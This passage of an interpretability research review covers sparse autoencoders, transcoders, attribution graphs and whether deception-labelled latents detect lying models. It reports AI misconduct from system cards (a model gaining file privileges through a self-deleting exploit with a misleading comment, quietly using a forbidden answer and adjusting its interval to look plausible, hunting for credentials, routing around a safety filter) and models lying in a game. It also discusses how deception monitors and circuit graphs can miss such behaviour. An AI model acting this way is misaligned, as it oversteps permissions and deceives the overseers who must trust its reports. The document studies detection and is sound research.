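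On the other view, the sparsity penalty creates the divisions. If so, changing the SAE's training objective should change the divisions even when the model stays the same, and an SAE trained on artificial data should produce divisions that were not built into the data. The model's later layers should also respond in the same way to latents that the SAE has separated.

The evidence clearly favours the sparsity penalty as the cause of absorption. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in data whose features they had chosen, and nested training cut it from 0.49 to 0.05 on activations from the same model. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. They seem right about the gaps in general latents, but a better objective would not necessarily find one true list of features.

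Splitting has a better claim to reflect real structure. Capital and lower-case letters really are different, and an SAE could hardly separate them if the activations didn't. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give broader evidence from word families, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They model each member as a shared direction plus a specific part of size α. If k members are present at once, giving each its own latent costs λk, where λ is the price of one active latent. A single latent for the family costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when

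λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

With α² = 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 for two members and 0.4 for four. Above the threshold, the specific latents disappear and the general one remains. This is the reverse of the "lion" case, but *HiPACE* calls both "absorption".

The researchers then tested real SAEs for Pythia 160M on word families that they hadn't used to develop their measure. The families' predicted thresholds were strongly related to how far the SAE's directions favoured the general concept over its members (rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers). This relationship didn't appear in groups that mixed members of different families. So the SAEs reflect real relations between concepts, but the results don't identify the right units. In the earlier layer, adding a member's direction raised the model's score for the family name by the same typical amount as adding the family direction. Zhang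 and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the family's directions as a group, not to any single one.

The SAE separated the Pythia latents for "the" and "whose" by context, but the model responded to both directions in much the same way. This result and the seed results count against treating every narrow latent as a real distinction.

Most plausibly, the differences SAEs pick up are often real, but the penalty and the dictionary size determine where the SAE draws the boundaries. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that further splitting can't always repair a bad boundary. The activations that turn on all of several ReLU latents form a region without holes or dents. If the activations for one member of a category lie in the middle of those for the other members, no such region can include the others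 and leave that member out.

### When a latent stays silent

Suppose an analyst finds a latent that is active on many examples of deception, labels it "deception", and uses it to monitor a model. The SAE may also have a narrower latent for, say, false claims about finished work. If the narrower latent has absorbed the deception direction, the "deception" latent can fail to activate on those claims, even though the model represents them as deceptive. Chanin and colleagues warn about using latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where an analyst needs to catch every case. They tested only spelling, so their results don't establish how often this happens with deception. Researchers have found "deception" latents that don't activate while a model lies, but absorption may not be the reason.

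A latent that catches 95 per cent of known examples may still miss the same kind of case every time, because it fails where a more specific latent exists. Checking a second SAE helps if it misses different cases, but that SAE may have no latent with the right label.

Bolik and colleagues found that, in the middle layers of the models they studied, about 60 per cent of the latents that stopped activating when they added an adjective had been active in earlier layers. A monitor that reads a single layer would miss this difference between layers.

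The information is often still recoverable. In the spelling experiments, a linear probe correctly classified words like "short" that the S latent missed, because the S direction was still in the activation. An analyst could also search for other latents whose directions contain the missing feature. Both checks require a direction for that feature, and Chanin and colleagues could compute one only because they had every word correctly labeled with its first letter.

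## Transcoder features that skip computation steps

Even a "deception" latent that activated in every case of deception wouldn't show what the model does next. To explain that, researchers have to trace how one latent affects another through the MLPs between them. This is difficult with SAE latents because each usually spreads over many neurons, and every neuron applies its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) avoids the problem by replacing the MLP with a transcoder.

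A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and uses its latents z (which researchers usually call "features") to predict the MLP's output y:

ŷ = Dz + c.

Olah admits that he underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes only what an activation contains, while a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a method the layer doesn't use. Treating a transcoder's latents as the model's own steps assumes that the sparsest accurate imitation of a layer also works the way the layer does. The training loss measures only error and sparsity, so it doesn't reward the transcoder for taking the same steps.

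### From latents to a graph of causes

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw an attribution graph, which shows how a model reached its output on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate outputs and some error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Attention patterns determine which positions in the text read from which others, and the researchers hold these fixed at their original values, along with the model's rescaling of activations. The effect of one latent on a later one is then a simple product:

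edge = activation of the earlier latent × weight between the two.

The weight measures how closely the direction the earlier latent writes aligns with the direction the later latent reads. A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a "Texas" latent might receive 1.2 from a "Dallas" latent, 0.3 from a "state" latent and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is then 2.0, and the graph explains the three-quarters that comes from the other latents.

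Holding attention fixed means the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to a latent for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed the transcoder to make the graphs shorter. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

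ŷ at layer l = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ.

With one transcoder per layer, the same feature often appears as a chain of near-identical latents. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole chain with one latent. In one comparison, this shortened the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The explanation of how Haiku handles the Dallas prompt came from a cross-layer transcoder.

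### A memorised input that the network never memorised

Olah's example starts with a network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 per cent of the data in one run. The transcoder learned an extra latent that is active on p and outputs p. The network has no such part and processes p like any other input.

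The sparsity penalty explains the extra latent. Copying the network's method on p takes three active latents, one for each 1, while the memorised latent can replace all three. This reduces the number of active latents by two on one input in twenty, or by 0.1 per input on average. Training also adjusted the transcoder's three ordinary latents so that they stayed inactive on p. Olah found that memorised latents depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

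The outputs match on p itself, but the methods give different results nearby. Suppose the memorised latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes it to all three outputs:

| First three inputs | Network's output | Memorised latent's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

Changing the first number affects only the first output in the network, but all three outputs in the transcoder. The Jacobian, a table of the derivative of every output with respect to every input, shows this difference. For these three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones in all nine entries.

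Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables,

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which is 6 in this example. Comparing whole tables would be too expensive in practice, so he compared their effects on random directions. The memorised latent disappeared, although the ordinary latents for the first three numbers came out slightly distorted.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that matching derivatives is a complete solution. A transcoder could match them artificially, using latents that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model, because superposition adds small derivatives that exist only because features share neurons.

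The Jacobians of real transcoders are far from matching those of the MLPs. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two. Latents that copy single neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining latents reached only about 0.05 by themselves. Superposition might explain some of the gap, but this is still a poor result for the latents that don't just copy neurons.

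*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also provides evidence in favour of transcoders, by testing them on a model whose true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. So imitating a computation may be a better way to find features than rebuilding activations. But a transcoder can find the right features in each layer and still connect them wrongly across layers.

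### Two steps that become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network where the connections themselves go wrong. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

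The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the first layer computes e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, while f and g are both ReLU(−3) = 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the answer is "true". If only one XOR were true, the sum inside the last ReLU would be 0 and the answer would be "false".

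The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, using eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is "true". The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. On the input above, a single latent detects the whole combination. It writes e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 directly to the second layer's output.

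| | Network | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the first layer | e and h | One latent for this exact input |
| Active in the second layer | i, which reads e and h | Nothing |
| Answer | 1 | 1 |
| Answer if e is erased between the layers | 0 | 1 |

A graph drawn from this transcoder would show the inputs causing the answer directly, with e and h as side effects, whereas in the network e and h cause the answer. A transcoder trained separately for each layer did recover the second step, since its second-layer latents took input only from e, f, g and h.

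Lange and colleagues trace the problem to how lightly training penalises writing to extra layers. In a TopK version, an active latent can write to any number of later layers with no added penalty. Other versions join all of a latent's output directions into one vector and penalise its length. If a latent writes with length 1 to each of nine layers, the joint length is √9 = 3, while the lengths for nine separate latents would add up to 9. (Absorption lowers the penalty by the same arithmetic.) Training therefore favours depth collapse, in which early latents take over work that the model does in several steps.

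The shortcut needs a latent for every combination that makes the answer true. Two XORs have four such combinations, but ten would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Lange and colleagues accept that such lookup tables may be impractical in larger problems, which would push a transcoder towards the real steps. But they may still be practical in some cases, because the largest transcoders have tens of millions of latents and some combinations occur far more often than others in a language model's input.

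They suggest penalizing each latent separately for every layer it writes to, or limiting each latent to the next few layers. They haven't tested either idea systematically, and an informal trial of the first on Qwen 3 made little difference to the distribution of active latents across layers. A strict limit would lose some of the benefit of cross-layer transcoders, because successive layers sometimes build up one feature together.

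### Whether the wrong steps matter if the answers are right

A critic of the XOR example could object that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs. The transcoder is right on all 16 inputs, so the critic could reasonably ask for an input where it fails, such as one with values between −1 and 1.

Lange and colleagues reply that such a test would be useful but would not be enough to establish faithfulness. If one model multiplied by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, both would give the same answer to any new input.

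The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can ignore a difference that never changes those outputs. But if a safety reviewer wants to know whether the model represents a particular fact on the way to its answer, a missing step is an error even if every output is right. A missing step can also cause wrong predictions about interventions. In the last row of the table, erasing e changes the network's answer but not the transcoder's, so anyone relying on the transcoder would wrongly expect the edit to have no effect.

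### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of depth collapse by training both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active latents at each layer, while the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later layers. They also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

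In Gemma 2 2B, researchers measured how much the latents in each layer contributed to the model's top answer on several dozen prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the total contribution grew roughly evenly from the first layer to the last, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less well controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

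The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", the per-layer graph shows two groups of latents working together. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb latents. It connects the "sell" latents mostly to latents in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply looks up a memorised text.

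The verb latents don't seem to be specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The latents are therefore hard to dismiss as an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. Still, the model may not have relied on them when completing the licence, a possibility that no steering test can rule out.

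Lange and colleagues call their evidence from real models indirect because nobody knows those models' true circuits. They accept that Gemma may really look up the licence, in which case the cross-layer graph would be the accurate one.

Other results suggest that depth collapse occurs but is only partial. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" latents activating a "Denmark" latent, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. But in the Dallas example, a cross-layer transcoder kept the intermediate Texas step, and interventions on Haiku confirmed that step.

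In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B a fixed budget of 360 active latents per token and let training divide them among 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, which they consider consistent with Lange and colleagues' account. But the allocation peaked in the middle, at 14.4 in layer 16, and only the last layers received almost none. This pattern is much milder than the one in GPT-2. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the number of active latents in a layer doesn't show whether they match the layer's own computation steps.

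Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. But a latent for a feature that several layers build together shouldn't resemble one neuron, so a transcoder that works as intended could also produce this result.

The most direct test of an attribution graph is to change a latent and compare the effects in the model with those the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first latent in the model. When they compared whole activations one layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. Attribution graphs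 are therefore more reliable for short links than for long chains, and a single link from a cross-layer latent may represent a long chain of steps in the model.

### What the latents leave out

No transcoder reproduces an MLP perfectly. The error term is the difference between the real output and the imitation:

error = y − ŷ.

Researchers add the error back so that the replacement behaves exactly like the model on the prompt they are studying. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this exact match holds only for that prompt, because each input has its own error terms. In the graph, error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues write "pop out of nowhere", affect other nodes but have no incoming edges.

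Error terms can be large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that a set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B missed 6 per cent of the variance at the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder missed an average of 27 per cent across layers.

Small gaps at each node also compound along a path. Suppose the answer and two latents before it each get 80 per cent of their input from tokens or other latents, and the rest from error nodes. Only 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of the influence on the answer then traces back to the prompt. Zhuo and colleagues report that, on average, 90 per cent of a node's input came from something other than an error node, but only 62 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt. The other 38 per cent started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

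The missing part contains more than noise. One experiment tested Gemma 2 2B on sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Replacing most of the SAEs' error terms at the last word with their averages cut the circuit's faithfulness score to 0.13. Restoring a few dozen latents in layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, so the error terms seem to contain information that the model needs to compute those latents. Part of the drop could come from putting the model in an unnatural state, but inserting error terms from a sentence with the other verb form made that form more likely, which suggests that they carry information about the particular sentence.

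Error terms also change when researchers intervene. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a test that set the later latents to exactly the values they take after an intervention but left the error term at its old value. The predicted effects were still off by 0.269 logits on average. Updating the error term as well removed the discrepancy. Knowing the latents perfectly may therefore not be enough to predict the effects of an intervention.

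The problem can be worst on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal latents. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, write that there are often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

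### How a check on the observer could disappear

None of these studies examined a model that detects when it is being tested, but their results suggest how an otherwise accurate graph could omit this step. Suppose a model infers from several cues that it is being tested, and a later layer combines this with the user's request to produce the response. As in the XOR network, the output depends on the intermediate result. A cross-layer transcoder could learn latents for common combinations of cue and request, each writing directly to the response. On prompts with those combinations, the graph would predict the model's answers and trace them to words that did affect them, but it would have no node for "being tested".

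The check could also be missing for other reasons. If the transcoder had no latents for the check, the check's effects would come from error nodes. If the check worked by changing which words the model attends to, holding attention fixed would hide it.

This is an inference from a toy network and indirect evidence, not a finding about any real model. A check that the model applies across many kinds of conversation might well get its own latent, as Texas did, because covering every combination separately would take too many latents. Shortcuts would more easily replace a check limited to a few familiar test formats.

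Comparing graphs from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders could expose some missing steps. A reviewer who already suspects that the model checks whether it is being tested could also compute a direction for "being tested" from examples and ablate it between layers. If the model's behaviour changes and no node in the graph accounts for the change, the graph has left out a step.

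## Deception-labelled latents tested on lying models

One way to use an SAE as a lie detector is to search its dictionary for latents with labels such as "deception" and check whether they activate when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tried this on models playing a party game that gave them a reason to lie. They also tried to stop the lies by suppressing the latents.

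### A game that rewards lying

The researchers adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. In their version, the model plays the Fascist Leader and wins at once if the other players elect it president. A fixed transcript covers five rounds and part of a sixth, ending just before the model's speech. Three of the four other players have nominated the model, and two demand to know if it is a Liberal or a Fascist. One adds that silence will count as an admission. Lying is against the rules, but the prompt says that nobody can check and that the next president can pardon it.

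The answer is easy to score, because a Fascist Leader who claims to be a Liberal is lying. All 38 models lied at least once, but this is a lenient criterion, and each model had only 2 to 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10 trials, while the strongest models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, lied every time. Renaming the teams Snails and Slugs to remove the politics made no obvious difference, as all six models tested on that version lied at least once.

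The prompt begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the results don't show that models lie without encouragement, which DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation matters less for testing latents, because the test only needs a model that lies. The role-play could still matter, because a model might represent "a player bluffing in a game" differently from "deceiving a user".

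### Silent latents in Gemma 2

To look inside Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for that model. They searched the automatic labels for words like "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". Four of the latents they found had these labels:

- deception and betrayal
- falsehoods in political speech
- deception and manipulation
- misinformation in news contexts

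All four stayed silent during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

The deception latents also did not activate on selected texts from an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. But GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma only read them, so this tests whether Gemma's latents respond to another model's deception.

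DeLeeuw and colleagues describe these results in words and give no activation rates. They also don't compare the lies with honest answers in the same game. The secrecy latent is hard to interpret without that comparison, because the prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, and the latent might be just as active when the model tells the truth.

### Steering that didn't stop the lie

For the steering experiments, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They chose over 100 latents by hand, many with labels about deception or lying, and adjusted them on a scale from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (as active as possible). The model, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail even when they set the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. Suppressing latents for bananas did keep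 the model from mentioning bananas.

An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became badly incoherent. Amplifying a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Amplifying the latent labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. The last result suggests that at least one deception-related latent can influence lying, even if suppressing such latents doesn't prevent it.

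The failed suppression is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppressing an inactive latent removes nothing, so for those latents the failure adds little to the finding that they weren't active. If several latents have the same effect, suppressing one leaves the others. The comparison with bananas is also uneven. A latent can make the vocabulary of bananas less likely, but "I am a Snail" contains no deceptive words and is a lie only because of the role the prompt assigned.

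### Insider trading on 149 prompts

DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they stopped relying on labels. They combined pieces of Scheurer and colleagues' prompts into 149 new ones designed to elicit insider trading from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, identified it but didn't make it, or did neither, which they counted as a refusal.

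They then ranked the latents by

|average activation when trading − average activation when refusing|.

They did this with two SAEs, one with labelled latents for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one without labels for a 70-billion-parameter model. When they plotted the latent activations in two dimensions, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters for both SAEs. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the combined activity of many unlabelled latents may be useful for assessing risk.

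The separation probably has little to do with deception, because the test compares trades with refusals, rather than lies with honest reports. A model can trade illegally and admit it. In the labelled SAE, the most discriminating latents were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order contains quantities and trading commands, and a refusal usually doesn't. A simple text search might also have separated the two groups.

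The experiment does show one advantage of labels, though. Even imperfect labels indicate what probably distinguishes the groups. A classifier trained on full activations might have separated the groups equally well without giving any hint that it was detecting orders.

### Four reasons for a silent latent

A latent labelled "deception" could fail to activate during a lie because the label is wrong, or because a narrower latent activates on this kind of lie instead (feature absorption). The information might also be spread over many latents, none of which is a good detector alone. Or the model might not represent any intent to deceive, and simply produce what a player in its position would say.

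| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The latent activates on stories about liars, but not when the model itself lies, even in simple cases |
| Absorption | The latent activates on most lies but misses one kind, where a narrower latent carries the deception direction |
| Spread over many latents | No single latent separates lies from honest answers, but a probe that reads many of them does |
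| No represented intent | No probe separates lies from honest answers, whether it reads the latents or the full activations |

Telling these apart requires honest answers that resemble the lies as closely as possible. In the party game, whether an answer is a lie depends on the combination of the model's role and its claim:

| Role given to the model | Claims to be a Liberal | Claims to be a Fascist |
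|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Honest | Lie |
| Fascist Leader | Lie | Honest |

A latent for being the Fascist Leader would respond to the bottom row, a latent for the word "Liberal" would respond to the left column, and only a latent for lying would respond to the two cells marked "Lie". All three would respond to the bottom-left cell, so looking at that cell alone, as the study mostly did, can't distinguish them. Filling the top-right cell would require a version of the game in which Liberals gain by posing as Fascists. DeLeeuw and colleagues call for more control conditions in future work.

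A group of latents can detect lies well even if each one does so poorly. Suppose each of 25 latents is on average half a standard deviation more active during lies. If their values are independent and follow a bell curve, each latent alone has an AUROC of 0.64, not far above chance. Adding them together multiplies the difference by 25 but the standard deviation by only 5, so the sum differs by 2.5 standard deviations and has an AUROC of 0.96. An analyst checking the latents one at a time would probably reject all 25. Real latents are zero most of the time, so the numbers would differ, but a group can still detect lies much better than any of its members.

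The fourth explanation is the hardest to establish, because a probe may fail simply because it is poorly designed. Written reasoning from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provides some evidence against this explanation. During the game, it noted that the system couldn't verify its answer and that Gemini could therefore lie. But the study didn't examine Gemini's latents, and a model that answers without writing out its reasoning may not form such a plan.

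For the Gemma latents, a wrong or misread label seems the most likely explanation. "Misinformation in news contexts" and "falsehoods in political speech" describe what a text is about, so there is little reason to expect latents with these labels to activate when a player claims to be a Liberal. Searching a dictionary for "deception" will find latents for the topic of deception, which don't necessarily detect the act.

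### Latents compared with full activations

If the problem is the labels, or that the signal is spread across many latents, a probe trained on all the latents together should still work. Kantamneni and colleagues studied probes on SAE latents in 2025, and Moustafa and colleagues tested such probes on lies in July 2026. They trained the same types of probe on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, about two-thirds of the way through the model, once using the full activations and once using the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. The training data mixed fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and they tested the probes on the same four kinds of lie as in their Mistral experiment.

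These are the AUROCs for logistic probes. The last two columns show probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, which read the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception:

| What the model lies about | Mixed training, full activations | Mixed training, latents | Same kind of lie, full activations | Same kind of lie, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
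| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The latents do about as well as the full activations, or slightly worse, so they don't fix the poor transfer to unfamiliar lies. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small gaps between the columns may be noise.

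The last two columns matter more for explaining the silent latents. The probes on latents didn't do much worse, as they would have if the information about lying had been in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. This suggests that the dictionary keeps most of the information about lying that a linear probe can use, at least in this model and layer. The result doesn't show whether one latent or thousands carry that information, since the probe could use any combination. Training probes that can read only one latent, then ten, then a hundred, would help to answer that.

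For someone who only wants a lie detector, this comparison favours probing full activations. A probe on latents also needs labelled examples, and computing the latents doesn't improve its accuracy.

### Latents active during real misconduct

The best evidence for deception-related latents comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about their tests of new models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes latents for concealment and strategic manipulation that were active while early versions of the model covered up their actions.

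To find these latents, Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and listed concepts of interest, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested. They didn't rely only on searching labels, but used an automated procedure that built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept and identified latents that corresponded to it. They also added latents that had stood out in transcripts they were already investigating.

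They then applied the latents to transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a latent's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a comparison set. This threshold catches many innocent transcripts, since 20 latents that each independently flag 1 per cent of ordinary transcripts would together flag about 18 per cent. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. This step addresses the difference between deceiving someone and reading or writing about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

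One of the cover-ups happened during ordinary coding work inside Anthropic. The model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges by inserting it into a configuration file, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a comment, the model gave an innocent reason for the deletion, that it would keep later file comparisons clean. Latents for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up, and a latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

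In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. A search it ran for another purpose was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that number without disclosing its source, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight". Latents for strategic manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active at that point.

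These cases are more realistic than a party game, and the latents fit the behaviour well. But the model's own text described the permissions exploit as "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how to make its interval look plausible, so the latents may partly have been responding to that text. Anthropic also doesn't compare the two cover-ups with similar sessions in which the model was honest, so it is unclear how unusual the activations were.

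The researchers tested some latents causally, though they describe no such test for the two cover-ups. In another episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, while a latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this latent made the model go back to ordinary methods. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, but by making the model flag the task as unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, while stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such latents carry both the idea of the action and a negative association with it.

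That finding makes the steering results from the party game harder to interpret. An analyst can't assume that a latent labelled "deception" promotes deception, or that suppressing it will make a model more honest. The latent could equally help inhibit deception.

Anthropic has since relied less on latents. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic analyses the model's internals using text descriptions of activations instead of latents. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on internals, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

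The September card also contains a behavioural test that could provide the missing comparisons. The researchers gave models coding tasks where the files contained the solution, such as in an earlier version of the code. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time. Runs where a model credits the source would make good honest examples, since the task and the leaked answer are the same. Leaving out a source is much closer to what a safety reviewer worries about than a speech by the leader of the Slugs, although it is an omission and not an outright lie.

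### Why activation is better evidence than silence

Suppose a latent is active in 60 per cent of deceptive transcripts and 1 per cent of honest ones, and that 1 transcript in 100 is deceptive. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the latent flags 60 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive is therefore

60 / (60 + 99) ≈ 38 per cent,

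up from 1 per cent before looking. Among the transcripts where the latent is silent, 40 are deceptive and 9,801 are honest, so the probability is still about 0.4 per cent. Activation makes deception about 38 times as likely, while silence only cuts the probability by a bit more than half.

A latent's activity is evidence of a lie only if the latent is rarely active in honest transcripts, which someone has to check. If the secrecy latent in Gemma is active in every round of the party game, its activity is no evidence of a lie. The usual false alarms are fairly easy to investigate, because a researcher can read the text and see whether the model was discussing deception or writing a story. It is harder to investigate why a latent was inactive during a lie, because any of the four explanations could apply and the transcript may show nothing unusual.

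Even a genuine activation supports only a limited conclusion. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety filter stopped the model from using a setting in a script to turn off permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then planned a version that let the user add the setting when starting the script. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of these. But descriptions from another tool suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong.

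Anthropic also notes that no worrying latents were active when the model wrote the database search that exposed the answer, and takes this as a sign that the search really was an accident. This is more convincing than a lack of active latents usually is, because latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active later in the same transcript, once the answer appeared. So the SAE could pick up something relevant in that setting. But latents that respond to having a forbidden answer don't necessarily respond to planning to get one, and a deliberately broad search might have looked the same.

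## Text descriptions of activations

Someone has to label a latent after training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) skip that step with the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation directly in English. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after using it in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

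### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model being studied:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one position, typically about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation h takes the place of one token's initial numbers in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
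3. The second copy, the reconstructor, stops at the layer h came from. It reads only the passages and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, so descriptions that lead to better estimates become more likely.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

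FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

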